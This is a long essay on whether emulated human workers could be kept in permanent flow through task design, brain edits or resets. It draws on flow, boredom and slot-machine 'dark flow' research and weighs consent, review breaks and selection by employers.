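Many of the workers had made their own jobs harder. A database clerk tried to beat her speed from the day before. An administrative assistant who had to leave at five noticed that it was 4:49 and wondered how much she could finish in eleven minutes. The accounts payable clerk balanced figures in time to ZZ Top. Like the accountant's race against the clock, these games bring back the uncertainty that practice has removed. They also show that workers can find such goals without a scheduler, at least if they have some control over how they work.

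Some workers, though, said they enjoyed the sameness itself, so games don't explain everything. Clapp and colleagues suggest that these people experience "relaxing flow", as opposed to the "exciting flow" of climbers and ocean sailors. But the quality checker also said her mind "kind of goes numb", which might be a pleasant trance rather than the alert state that makes flow seem so valuable.

The interviews can't show how common this is, because Clapp and colleagues accepted only people who confirmed in writing that they had felt flow at work. This excluded anyone who had been bored by the same job for seven years. The researchers also began each interview by reading out a description of flow. Still, a few credible cases are enough to show that some human brains can keep returning to flow in simple work for years without being edited.

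### When there is nothing left to learn

Computer scientists who want machines to explore have a different explanation of why a familiar task loses its appeal. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, survey attempts to give learning programs something like curiosity. They distinguish extrinsic rewards, such as points in a game, from intrinsic ones, which come from the activity itself. Only intrinsic rewards depend on what the learner has experienced before. The hundredth coin in a game is worth as much as the first, but something that was surprising yesterday may not be surprising today.

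Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose work Aubret and colleagues build on, holds that living things want to compress the information they receive, that is, to find patterns that let them describe it more briefly. In his theory, the reward comes from getting better at this. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan similarly proposed rewarding robots for learning progress, the rate at which their predictions improve. Such a robot would soon lose interest in a blank screen, which it can already predict, and in television static, which it will never get better at predicting. A ball it is just learning to roll would be far more rewarding.

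These theories make a different prediction about how long flow can last, although they were not designed to explain it. If the accountant reaches a success rate of 50 per cent and stays there for ten years, her I(M;E) is still 1 bit, the highest value that two outcomes allow, so the informational theory predicts that the work will still absorb her. But her learning progress is zero, so if absorption depends on learning, she should have lost interest long ago. Similarly, Rock, Paper, Scissors against a random opponent always stays uncertain, but players have nothing to learn after the first few rounds.

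If uncertainty is enough for flow, an employer could keep emulations in flow indefinitely with one well-designed game. If flow needs learning progress, every fixed task will eventually stop producing flow, and only new tasks, edits or forgetting can help. Existing experiments don't show which is true, because fifty rounds is too few for anyone to get tired of a game. People who play slot machines for years are some evidence that uncertainty is enough, although many of them wrongly believe they are learning something. The office workers who race the clock may still be improving slightly after several years, but those who love the sameness don't fit either theory well.

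### Raising the difficulty

The most natural way to prolong flow is to give the accountant harder work as she improves. This keeps her learning, requires no change to her brain, and satisfies both theories.

The steps up in difficulty would have to be small. A harder item in the pile was one of the things that ended flow for the office workers, because they had to stop and find out what to do. The musicians also lost focus in technically difficult passages. A scheduler who waits until the accountant is bored and then sends her something very hard may just replace her boredom with interruption.

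It might also work for only some people. Reuteler-Maggio and colleagues compared each employee's ratings of challenge and skill over the three weeks. In Csikszentmihalyi's model, people stay in flow by letting the two rise together, but only 13 of the 60 employees showed this pattern. Another 20 showed no clear relationship, and 27 felt less skilled the more challenged they felt. On a scale from 0 to 100, flow averaged 76 among those whose ratings rose together and 62 among those whose ratings moved in opposite directions. In the latter group, the two ratings together were a poor predictor of how much flow people felt.

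The difference may lie in the jobs rather than the people. The 13 employees also reported more challenge, averaging 72 compared with 45 for the 27. Someone whose few challenges are broken software and angry customers will naturally feel unskilled when facing them. Better challenges might change her pattern, but the study can't show whether they would.

The supply of suitable work is also a problem in the long run. A chain of shops produces a limited number of interesting discrepancies, and at a thousand times human speed the accountant would live through a year in under nine hours. She could take up tax law after mastering accounts, and then something else, which would give her decades of variety. But with each change she would go from being an expert who finds 99 per cent of the errors to a beginner who finds half, and someone would have to cover the losses from her mistakes.

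### Removing boredom

An editor could leave the work unchanged and remove the boredom that makes an emulation want something else. *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders* (Gurrieri, Gambini and colleagues, 2026) defines boredom as an unpleasant state in which a person wants to engage in something meaningful but feels unable to. Work can be boring because it is too simple, too complicated or seemingly pointless. The paper reviews evidence that boredom signals people to shift their attention, and so encourages them to explore, learn and try new approaches.

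This definition helps separate several edits that could all be called "removing boredom". An editor could remove the accountant's wish to be engaged, but this would produce something close to apathy, a lack of motivation to start anything, which Gurrieri and colleagues distinguish from boredom. She would neither mind the invoices nor be absorbed in them. The editor could instead make it easier for her to engage with the invoices, which amounts to a proneness edit. Or he could keep the signal but make it less unpleasant, so that she noticed the work had become stale but didn't suffer from it.

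Only the proneness edit would prolong flow. The others would at best make its absence more bearable.

Suppose one of the shops has closed, but a software fault keeps sending its old invoices. A bored accountant will sooner or later ask why she is still matching them, but one who can't be bored may continue for years. She may also never look for a quicker method, since the old one doesn't bother her. Over a whole workforce, the loss could be considerable, because nobody would feel pressure to abandon tasks that had stopped being useful.

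Boredom has drawbacks of its own. Gurrieri and colleagues link a lasting tendency to it with depression, anxiety and addiction, and bored people sometimes turn to gambling or other risks for stimulation. Most of this evidence is correlational, so boredom may be a symptom of these problems as much as a cause. But boredom is only useful as a signal to change activity if the bored person can act on it. Gurrieri and colleagues report that psychiatric patients are more bored in closed wards than in open ones. The patients may differ in other ways, but being unable to leave could well be part of the reason. An emulation who has no say in her work is in a similar position, because she will keep feeling an urge to do something else that she can't act on. Removing her boredom would help her a little, but giving her a choice of tasks would help more.

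### A fresh start every morning

A reset keeps the work and the brain as they are but removes the practice. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, suggested a milder treatment that would adjust the emulation's brain chemistry before every shift so that she feels as if she has just come back from a holiday. This would cure her tiredness but leave her memories alone, so a puzzle she had solved a thousand times would still be familiar.

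A full reset makes the puzzle new again. If the saved accountant finds half the discrepancies, she will find about half of them every day for as long as the employer likes, and I(M;E) will start each morning at 1 bit. The reset also satisfies the learning theories, because intrinsic reward depends on past experience, which the reset restores. She can therefore make the same progress and enjoy it every day. Her uncertainty is justified, unlike a false belief about her chances, because she really might fail.

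The employer has to choose which version to save, and the most absorbed version isn't the most useful. A copy saved when she catches 50 per cent of the errors has the most suspense, but she leaves the other half in the books. One who catches 99 per cent does excellent work with almost no suspense. At 90 per cent she misses one error in ten and still gets 0.47 bits from each attempt, which may be a tolerable compromise. Saving her too early could also keep her from becoming absorbed, since some of the office workers needed to know a task well before they could lose themselves in it. A copy saved on her first day would be a nervous beginner every day.

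Resetting doesn't give her permanent flow in the sense of a single, continuous state. Her employer sees a thousand good days, but from her point of view there has been only one, plus whatever she remembers from before the save.

### Are a thousand identical hours as good as a thousand different ones?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do with their lives if technology had solved every practical problem. He worries, among other things, that they might run out of interesting things. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes a passage in which he suggests that a reader might find nothing more of interest in Shakespeare after a few decades of study. With tea, however, "you can always put another kettle on," and the 162,330th cup may be as enjoyable as one from a century earlier.

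Flow seems to have something of both. The accountant's pleasure in being absorbed could return each time, like the pleasure of tea. But finding an error might be good partly because it is interesting, and if interest depends on what a person has already done, finding the same transposed digits for the thousandth time adds little to her life. A reset makes the discovery feel new, but whether it is new depends on whether we consider only that day or the whole series of days.

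Suppose an hour of flow is worth 10 units for its pleasure and 10 for its interest. On one view, the value of its interest halves each time she repeats the hour, whether or not she remembers it. A thousand different hours are then worth 20,000 units, while a thousand identical ones are worth 10,000 for pleasure and only about 20 for interest. On the opposing view, an hour's value depends only on how it feels. The reset accountant feels as interested in the last hour as in the first, so both series are worth 20,000.

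A comparison with pain supports the opposing view. If somebody gave the accountant an hour of toothache, reset her and did it again, the second hour would hurt as much as the first. Nobody would excuse it because she had already been through an identical one. If repetition doesn't cancel the badness of pain, it is hard to see why it should cancel the goodness of pleasure. A defender of variety can accept this and still say that interest is a different kind of good, which belongs to a whole life rather than to a single hour. The repeated hours in the example would then keep half their value.

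It also matters whether the accountant survives each reset. If she does, she has a very long life with only one kind of day in it. If each reset instead ends one short-lived person and starts another, each person has one interesting day and repeats nothing. That avoids the problem of repetition, but a thousand people each lose their future at the end of a shift.

An emulation would hardly ever work through strictly identical hours. If she started from the same state and got the same inputs, she would do exactly the same thing, apart from any randomness built into the model, and her employer would already have the results. He resets her to deal with new invoices, so her days will be similar but not identical. Bostrom imagines that a life without further growth could still be "like a living kaleidoscope", with patterns that keep changing within fixed rules. A year of discrepancies might look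 like that to somebody who remembered them all, but the accountant remembers only those she has seen since her last reset.

Astral Codex Ten describes something closer to a voluntary reset. People who know too much for sport to be exciting might go to a place where the relevant knowledge doesn't exist, or live as Napoleon for a century with little or no memory of who they were before. A century leaves time for ambitions, friendships and regrets. An employer could reset the accountant every ten years instead of every morning, giving her time to learn her trade and see what became of the people she trained. The employer would have to accept her early mistakes once a decade, and she would still have to put up with some years in which the work had become too easy for her.

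## Flow that was not chosen

A person who gives up her memories to live as Napoleon for a century has at least chosen to do it. The accountant's employer decides what she works on, when she starts again and perhaps how her brain works, so she may be deeply absorbed every day in a life she never agreed to. She may not have chosen accountancy, she may not care whether the shops' books balance, or she may be unable to stop. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a conscript who didn't choose to fight may still believe in the war, and a volunteer may stop believing in it but not be allowed to leave the army.

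### Assigned work

People can reach flow in tasks that someone else chose, and most laboratory studies of flow depend on this. In the exam study, students who found their compulsory statistics problem just right reported more flow than people who said the same of the voluntary French class. The two activities differ too much for this to show that compulsion helps, but compulsion didn't prevent flow.

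Being told to do something can still spoil it. For *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (2017), Dixon, Stange and colleagues recruited 153 people at an Ontario casino who played slot machines at least once a month, and asked each to play 500 spins on a simulator inside a real slot-machine cabinet. Fifteen pressed the button so often, in at least one case more than 5,000 times, that the researchers dropped their data. These players apparently wanted to get it over with, although they regularly paid to do much the same thing in their own time.

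According to Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, people need to feel competent, to be close to others and to act with autonomy. By autonomy they mean acting for reasons one accepts as one's own, which is compatible with taking orders. A nurse who gives a patient his medicine at three in the morning because she cares about him is autonomous in this sense, even if she would rather be asleep, while a clerk who stays late only because he would feel guilty leaving is not. Under this theory, then, whether the accountant cares about the books matters more than whether she applied for the job.

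Studies of work find that autonomy and flow go together, but they don't separate these two kinds of freedom well. In 2005 Arnold Bakker surveyed 178 music teachers. Those with more autonomy, feedback and support were more likely to feel that their challenges matched their skills, and teachers who felt this match tended to report more flow. Clive Fullagar and Kevin Kelloway followed 40 architecture students through a fifteen-week semester and found more flow when studio work gave them more autonomy and used a wider variety of skills. These students had already chosen to study architecture. Neither study assigned autonomy at random, so teachers who love their work may simply notice their freedom more.

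In *Reconciling Csikszentmihalyi's Broader Flow Theory With Meaning and Value in Digital Games*, Salisbury and Tomlinson argue, like Barthelmäs and Keller, that the person has to value the activity. They add that what she values depends on her cultural background. An employer could look for an accountant who already loves tidy books, or he could edit an accountant until she does.

After that edit she would sincerely endorse the goal of her work, but her employer would have caused that endorsement. Parents and teachers also shape people's tastes without being chosen, as defenders of editing can point out, but parents don't usually profit from every hour their child spends on a taste they gave her, and they can't stop her from questioning it as an adult. One test is to tell the accountant where her love of tidy books came from and see whether she still wants to keep it. This works only if the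 editor hasn't also changed how she reacts to such news.

Endorsing a goal doesn't make it a good one, either. Csikszentmihalyi warns in *Flow* that people can find flow in harmful activities, such as burglary and designing the atomic bomb. An accountant absorbed in making the totals agree may be helping a director hide a theft. If an edit has made her less likely to pause her work, she is also less likely to wonder why he keeps asking her to move the same sum.

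### Loving something and being unable to leave it

The psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguishes two kinds of passion for an activity someone loves. A person with a harmonious passion does the activity freely and fits it into the rest of her life, while a person with an obsessive passion feels an inner pressure to do it, even when it conflicts with other things she cares about. In a 2003 survey of 539 college students, Vallerand and colleagues found that harmonious passion went with more flow and positive feeling during the activity, while obsessive passion went with more shame, and with distress when people couldn't do it. They also found that cyclists who kept riding through the Quebec winter, when the roads are icy, had more obsessive passion than those who stopped.

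An edit that makes the accountant love invoices could produce either kind. If it strengthens the pull of the work and changes nothing else, she will start to put invoices ahead of things that used to matter to her, such as seeing her friends. She would have become obsessive without anyone intending it. Her employer might not notice, because for the first few months she would just seem very keen.

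### The machine zone

The best-documented case of people who can't leave a flow-like state comes from Las Vegas, where the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years among machine gamblers for *Addiction by Design* (2012). One of them, a hotel worker called Mollie, began with short sessions of video poker at weekends and went on to spend whole pay cheques in two-day binges. She cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. Winning excited her at first, but as she played more she understood her chances better and became "wiser, but also weaker, less able to stop." She puts her winnings back into the machine and says she plays "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters."

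Nobody had tricked her about the odds. MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction* reports that Schüll met no gamblers who believed they had a winning system. Another player was irritated when she won, because she had to wait while the machine counted up the jackpot. A third compared the machine to a vacuum cleaner, because it "sucks the life out of me, and sucks me out of life." Mental Health Foundation of New Zealand's *Addiction by Design* quotes Schüll describing what hooks these players as a "world-dissolving state of subjective suspension and affective calm".

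PocketGamer.biz's *Why casino games work without real money* quotes a gambler who was sometimes so tired that they "actually wanted to lose, so that I could go home." Winning meant staying until that money was gone too. The gambler had chosen to play, no longer cared about winning, and wanted to stop, but couldn't while there was credit left. People can crave an activity long after they stop enjoying it. The article also says some players jammed the buttons down with toothpicks so the machine would play by itself. These players were hardly doing anything, which makes the machine zone look less like climbing and more like a state lock.

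Schüll's gamblers are not typical, because she worked in an addiction treatment programme and sought out compulsive players. Most people who play slot machines can stop, and according to MIT News, only 1 to 2 per cent of Americans have disordered gambling. But the same article cites studies in which that small group supplies 30 to 60 per cent of machine revenue, so manufacturers have good reason to design machines for them.

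Csikszentmihalyi saw a milder version of the danger in activities he admired. Dixon and colleagues quote his warning that a person who keeps seeking flow can become "captive of a certain kind of order" and unwilling to face the ambiguities of ordinary life. They took the name "dark flow" from a study of big-wave surfers who had become dependent on surfing. So skilled activities can cause the problem too, and an employer can't avoid it just by giving the accountant real discrepancies to find.

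### How a slot machine keeps people absorbed

A slot machine requires no skill, but its results are always uncertain and arrive every few seconds. Older machines have one line of symbols, and most spins end in silence. Newer ones let a player spread her bet over twenty or more lines. If she bets 20 cents and gets 15 back, she has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays the music and animations of a win. Dixon and colleagues call this a loss disguised as a win.

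After exclusions, the study included 136 gamblers, who each played 250 spins on a one-line game and 250 on a twenty-line game. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and paid back 92.4 per cent of the money staked, so players lost the same amount on each, but the games differed in how they paid the money back.

| Money back from a 20-cent spin | Twenty-line game | One-line game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 168 spins | 237 spins |
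| Less than the stake | 49 spins | 0 spins |
| Small win (up to 80 cents) | 21 spins | 2 spins |
| Large win ($1 or more) | 12 spins | 11 spins |

On the twenty-line game, the machine played a celebration on about one spin in three, compared with one in nineteen on the other game. A hidden sensor measured how hard people pressed the button for the next spin, because people press harder when they are excited. They pressed harder after a disguised loss than after an ordinary one, and as hard as after a small win. About three-quarters preferred the twenty-line game.

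In *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect During Multiline and Single-Line Slot Machine*, Kruger, Dixon and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment with 110 regular players, stopping them every fifty spins to ask what they were thinking about. Among people playing their first game, those on the twenty-line version were thinking about the game at an average of 4.3 of the six checks, compared with 3.3 for those on the one-line version. The frequent noise and lights apparently bring players' attention back when it drifts. But average flow on a scale from 0 to 4 was only 1.42 for the twenty-line game and 1.32 for the one-line game, far below the absorption of Mollie's two-day binges.

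Recent experiments have varied the noise and lights directly. *Effects of Audiovisual Cues on Game Immersion during Simulated Slot Machine Gambling* (Arshad, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025) tested 156 students at three intensities. The medium setting was more immersive than the lowest, but the highest was not the most immersive, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Cherkasova (2026) reports from a series of experiments, in the conference abstract *Bells and Whistles*, that such feedback deepens immersion and makes people play faster. An employer could easily add a chime to an accountant's ledger. If it played whenever she posted an invoice, even to the wrong account, it would present her mistakes as successes, as a slot machine does with a disguised loss.

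### Low mood and escape

Dark flow is most common among the people it harms. In the 2017 experiment, it correlated with the severity of gambling problems at 0.57 on the twenty-line game, and with symptoms of depression at 0.51. Dixon and colleagues think that slot machines interrupt some depressed people's brooding about their lives. Some problem gamblers had told the researchers that playing slots was the only time they weren't thinking about the sadness in their lives.

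The later evidence is weaker. Kruger and colleagues report that in a follow-up with 129 players, the correlation with depression was 0.46 but the one with gambling problems was only 0.25. In their own study, the correlation with gambling problems was about 0.2 and the link with depression disappeared. They suspect that their questions every fifty spins broke the players' absorption. Their sample may also be part of the reason, since correlations are harder to see with fewer severe cases. The 2017 researchers had deliberately recruited problem gamblers, who made up 29 per cent of their players, compared with 12 per cent in 2021. Arshad and colleagues again found more immersion among students with more gambling problems and, at the medium setting, among those who were more depressed, anxious or stressed.

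None of this shows that low mood comes first. Losing a month's wages at a machine is itself depressing, so gambling and low mood could make each other worse. *I want control and I imagine I have it*, an interview study of people with gambling problems in Sweden, describes such a loop. Participants spoke of gambling as a "bubble" in which they felt competent and in control, while their lives outside it were out of control. As their lives got worse, they wanted more to be in the bubble. The accountant under a state lock, who still feels in control when the totals are out by a million, would be in a similar bubble.

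Dixon, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) call dark flow pleasurable but maladaptive in *Reward reactivity and dark flow in slot-machine gambling*. In both the 2017 and 2021 experiments, people who reported more gambling problems were more absorbed in the games but enjoyed them no more than anyone else. These results are a bad sign for any edit that aims at absorption and assumes that pleasure will follow.

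A defender of permanent flow could reply that most of the harm of dark flow happens outside it. The gambler comes home to an empty bank account and a furious husband. An emulation in flow at her desk spends no savings, and if she was depressed before, she gets relief without these losses. I think this reply rebuts the claim that absorption is harmful in itself. But Mollie could tell Schüll what the machines had done to her because she was not at a machine when she said it. An emulation who never leaves flow will never express regret, so nobody can infer from her silence whether she has something to regret.

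### What a contented report is worth

People absorbed in an activity miss things around them. In *Measuring the Slot Machine Zone with Attentional Dual Tasks* (2017), gamblers watched for targets away from the game while they played, and among experienced players, those with more severe gambling problems detected fewer. Schüll says that players' ability to make decisions also shifts during a session. A person has to step back from what she is doing and compare it with something else to conclude that she would rather stop. An editor who keeps her absorbed by weakening her self-monitoring is weakening the process she would need to reach that conclusion.

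Suppose half of all edited accountants would want to leave if they could think about it clearly. In an ordinary interview, perhaps 90 per cent of those who would want to stay say they are content, and so do 20 per cent of those who would want to leave, out of politeness or fear. The probability that an accountant who says she is content would want to stay is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 per cent. Under a state lock, 99 per cent of both groups might say they are content, so her answer would leave the probability at 50 per cent.

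But if an accountant says she wants to get out despite her artificial contentment, her employer should take that very seriously. The problem is also much smaller with a proneness edit, because she still drops out of flow when the ledger crashes or she runs out of work, and someone can then ask her what she wants.

### Agreeing beforehand

The obvious remedy is to ask the accountant before the edit, while her judgement is intact. People already make binding agreements like this, as when gamblers ask a casino to refuse them entry for a year. Emulation makes her choice better informed than most human ones, because she could try the edit for a week, have it removed, and then decide while remembering that week. She may remember the experience as better than it was, as people perhaps always do with flow, but she would know far more than someone who had only read a description of it.

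Prior consent fails if the consequences of refusing are too severe. When wages barely cover the hardware, an accountant who turns down the edit may find that nobody will pay to run her. If she agrees because the alternative is not to exist, her choice is hardly free. Prior consent also weakens as the period it covers gets longer. Someone can roughly foresee what a week of flow would be like, but not a thousand years of it. A person who takes a hard job at twenty can usually resign at thirty, when she has come to want other things. An accountant locked in flow couldn't come to want other things, so her original consent would have to stand for ever.

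A person's consent can carry over to her copies. If she agrees on Monday and her employer makes a thousand copies of her on Tuesday, every copy remembers agreeing. If she knew she might wake up as any of them, each copy has as good a claim to have consented as the original. But if she assumed someone else would do the work, a copy who wakes up having to do it has a fair complaint.

### Breaks for review

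An employer could instead lift the edit at intervals and ask her whether she wants to go on. Gambling regulators have tried a similar measure, mandatory play breaks. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* explains that this is partly because gamblers find it hard to keep to limits they set for themselves.

Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023), in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, studied 23,234 customers of Norway's national gambling operator. The researchers randomly assigned each customer a forced break of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes, which the website imposed after an hour of continuous play. After longer forced breaks, people voluntarily stayed away for longer. But an earlier analysis of the same experiment found that they bet as much as before once they came back, and most of the effect faded when the experiment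 ended.

Other studies disagree about whether breaks help. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reviews one in which a 90-second break changed nothing. In another, an hour's break after ten deposits in a day raised the share of people who stopped gambling that day because of a break, from 0.1 to 45 per cent. Hopfgartner and colleagues cite a laboratory study of 141 students in which longer breaks increased craving. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* suggests that breaks may backfire unless they come with messages that prompt people to assess their own behaviour. In the Norwegian experiment, however, telling players how much they had won or lost that day made no difference.

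This suggests that the accountant's review has to last long enough for her to come fully out of flow and for any craving to pass. If her employer asks too early, she may say "put me back" for the same reason Mollie would. Fifteen minutes in a twelve-hour day would take about 2 per cent of her working time, which even a poor emulation could perhaps afford. For a spur with a one-hour task it would take 25 per cent, so an employer would be tempted to review only a few spurs and assume that the rest agreed.

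The employer would also be tempted to make it hard for the accountant to say no. *Sludge, dark patterns and dark nudges* cites a study of gambling websites regulated in Great Britain. Thirty per cent printed their safer-gambling links in a colour that hardly stood out from the background, and searching for "limit" didn't lead to the relevant tools on 90 per cent. Even regulated companies did this, so someone other than the employer would have to run the accountant's reviews.

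Very small interruptions may help too. In *Putting the Brakes on Slot Machine Gambling*, an unreviewed master's thesis, Oliveira (2026) added short delays before spins on a simulated machine. With the delays, people gambled for less time when they were free to stop and were more aware of time passing, but reported no reliable difference in flow or enjoyment. Schüll thinks slowing the machines down is a mistake, because people may play for longer on the same money. If Oliveira's result holds up in real casinos, a worker could keep most of her flow and still be better at noticing when she has had enough.

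### An unedited copy as judge

Emulation allows a safeguard that gamblers don't have. The employer could save a copy of the accountant from before the edit, wake the copy once a year, show her what her edited self has been doing and ask whether the flow should continue. The copy has the same memories and values as the person who went into flow, and the edit hasn't affected her judgement.

However, the saved copy can see the edited life only from outside. If she watched her edited self match invoices for a year with a faint smile, she might be horrified even though it felt wonderful, or reassured even though it felt like nothing. An edited copy with the edit removed would know what it had been like, but might also want it back. The saved copy's knowledge also goes out of date. After ten years under a proneness edit, the working accountant may have new friends and new ambitions, and the saved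 copy would be judging her life by the standards she held ten years earlier.

The employer can also ask many copies and keep only a favourable answer. Suppose a saved copy's answer depends on the time of day and how the question is put, and it has a 5 per cent chance of approving. If he wakes twenty copies in different circumstances, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. He can then delete the others and file the approval.

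Even an honest judge can't consent on her counterpart's behalf. Before the copies separated, there was one accountant, who could agree to things for her own future. Afterwards there are two, and what happens to one no longer happens to the other. An identical twin may be the best available witness to what her unconscious sister would want, but that doesn't entitle her to sign her sister up for a job. Copies share a whole past as well as their genes, so the judge is better informed than a twin would be, but her counterpart would still be the one doing the work. The judge may also have a reason of her own to say yes, if refusing would mean doing the invoices herself.

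Her verdict can still count as evidence, but her approval needn't count as much as her objection. If she objects, the employer should end the edit and ask the edited accountant directly. He still has to ask even if she approves. This rule has little downside when the edit is reversible, and it removes most of the advantage of choosing a judge who is likely to approve.

### The escape hatch

*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives as its worst case an emulation on a steep treadmill who wishes she had never been born. Her next break will be her death, more than 49 years away. Because nobody can rule such lives out, Bostrom thinks it could be desirable to have "some sort of escape hatch" that would let emulations choose death if their lives became permanently worse than not existing. He also wants somebody to be able to intervene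 if things in general go badly wrong.

The hatch would help the woman on the treadmill, because she knows exactly how miserable she is. It would do little for someone who can't form the thought that she wants to leave. The gambler knew where the casino's exit was and still longed to lose. The accountant would be in a worse position under a state lock, because she wouldn't even have that longing.

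Death is also a drastic remedy for a bad job. An accountant who would like to be a gardener, or just to feel bored for an afternoon, needs a way to leave flow without dying. If she does choose death, her employer can start another copy from a version saved before she became unhappy. He loses only a few days' work, and the one person who was complaining is gone. Resetting her every morning would also prevent her from choosing death if she needs several days to decide. An outside body could at least count how many copies choose death and forbid employers to restart a version whose copies keep choosing it.

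With Bostrom's hatch, an emulation stays in flow unless she opens it. It would be safer for the edit to switch off every evening and stay off until she asks for it again. She would have to wait until the craving had passed before asking, and someone other than her employer would have to offer her other work she could live on. She might well ask for the edit every morning for years, but she would spend part of each day out of flow so that she could decide.

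## Whether employers of emulations would select for flow

The accountant will spend her evenings out of flow only if her employer can afford it or is forced to allow it. A more hopeful view is that employers won't need to be forced, because the people who do the best work tend to be happiest doing it.

### The selection argument

*Does life flow towards flow?*, a post on Hanson's blog by another contributor, argues that people work best in flow and that some enter it much more easily than others. Employers will make the most copies of whoever works best, so the typical emulation will be prone to flow, even if no employer cares how she feels.

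Hanson had already argued that emulations might be content with long hours and low wages, since employers would copy people who like hard work. In his review of *The Age of Em* on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a company with a thousand openings for programmers. It finds one excellent, hard-working programmer and copies her a thousand times. The company doesn't have to persuade anyone else to love programming, because it copies only her. Alexander dislikes this future, but he admits that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day.

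According to the blog post, Hanson's argument has a gap. Some people love their work, but others may do it better while loving it less, and employers would then copy those others. If flow makes people both happy and productive, employers who select for productivity would also select for happiness.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggests another way contented people could come to dominate. If emulations can refuse copying, those who expect their copies to be happy will agree to it more often. This would favour contented people even if they worked no better than anyone else. Unfortunately, it would also favour people who are too optimistic about their copies' lives.

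The post's author would be more hopeful about the long run if flow were common among hunter-gatherers, or if other species had something like it. That would suggest that flow helps creatures with the tasks they evolved for, such as tracking an antelope, but it would be much weaker evidence that flow helps with work like bookkeeping.

### Does flow improve performance?

People in flow perform better on average, but not by much. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between flow states* (Harris, Allen and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies of sport and computer games with 2,521 participants, leaving out studies in which people rated their own performance. The correlation between flow and performance was 0.31, and almost the same in sport as in games. Flow and performance therefore shared about a tenth of their variation. No study found that people in flow did worse, though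 this may be partly because researchers don't publish such results.

The link looks stronger in paid work. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Antecedents and outcomes of work-related flow*, combined seven samples totaling 2,320 people and found a correlation of 0.39 between flow and job performance, or 0.44 after correcting for unreliable measurements. Flow also correlated with creativity, at 0.35 after the same correction. But of the 113 papers in their full review, two-thirds measured everything at one time and only two reported experiments.

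None of this shows that flow improves performance, because good performance may also produce flow, or at least the memory of it. Harris and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who received false praise after a tracking task recalled having been more focused and confident during it, however well they had done. Athletes who fill in a flow questionnaire after winning may be making the same mistake. In another study, nine people each played a driving game forty times. Their flow rose and fell with how well each run had gone, but it did not increase as they became better drivers.

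In 2019, Harris and two colleagues came closer to a direct test. They asked 33 people to drive in a simulator and told them to focus either on something external or on themselves. The external focus produced more flow but no faster times. With so few drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement, but the result still weakens the case for flow as a way for employers to get more work done.

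Flow could also help by making people want to practise. Harris and colleagues describe three studies of marathon runners, in which flow during the race did not predict finishing times. In one of the studies, flow during training did predict them, perhaps because runners who enjoyed training did more of it. An employer of emulations has little need for this benefit, since he can copy someone who has already practised, and a spur who lives for an hour will not improve much even if she is keen.

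Whether flow causes good work or good work causes flow matters little to the selection argument. If good accountants are often in flow only because their work goes well, an employer who copies the best one still gets somebody who is often in flow. But an employer who pays for an edit that makes an accountant more prone to flow will get better work only if flow causes it. Otherwise the accountant will be happier but find no more errors than before.

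### The best accountant in a million

Even a modest correlation could have a large effect if employers choose from enough people. Suppose that proneness to flow correlates with productivity at 0.3, and that an employer copies the most productive of a million accountants. If productivity follows a normal distribution, the best of a million people will on average be 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. Her expected proneness to flow is the correlation multiplied by that figure:

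0.3 × 4.86 = 1.46

So she would probably be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in proneness to flow, higher than 93 per cent of people. The table shows how much this depends on the correlation.

| Correlation between flow-proneness and productivity | Expected flow-proneness of the best accountant (standard deviations above average) | Chance that she is less flow-prone than average |
|---|---|---|
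| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 0.44 | 2.1 | 1% |

The calculation assumes that both traits are normally distributed, that the relationship between them is linear even among extraordinary people, and that the employer can measure productivity perfectly. If his trials of the candidates correlate with their true productivity at only 0.7, the expected flow-proneness of the person he picks falls from 1.5 to about 1.0. The assumption of linearity is also doubtful, because someone nearly five standard deviations better than her colleagues may find all the available work too easy to absorb her.

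A more serious problem is that nobody knows the right correlation. The figure of 0.3 is close to what Harris and colleagues found, but nearly all their studies measured how much flow people had felt in a particular race or game, not how easily they enter flow in general. In one of the exceptions, a study of 40 cricketers, those who usually had more flow also had higher batting averages. Confidence may explain much of this, because how able the players thought they were accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in their flow. Liu and colleagues found too few studies of flow-proneness at work to pool.

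In the Polish tracking task, general proneness to flow also correlated only weakly with actual flow, at between 0.13 and 0.26. With correlations of that size, an accountant 1.5 standard deviations above average in proneness would have only about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more flow than the average person in any one task. The difference would probably be larger averaged over many tasks, but still far short of permanent flow.

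An employer who wanted flow for its own sake could instead choose the most flow-prone of the million accountants. She would be 4.86 standard deviations above average in proneness to flow, but her expected productivity would be only 1.46 standard deviations above average. The employer's competitors would have copies of the most productive accountant, so he would soon go out of business.

### Whatever feelings pay

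An employer who picks the most productive person also selects for every other trait that correlates with productivity. If worrying about mistakes correlates with good accountancy at 0.3, an accountant who is 5 standard deviations better than average would be expected to worry 1.5 standard deviations more than average. She could be unusually prone to both flow and worry.

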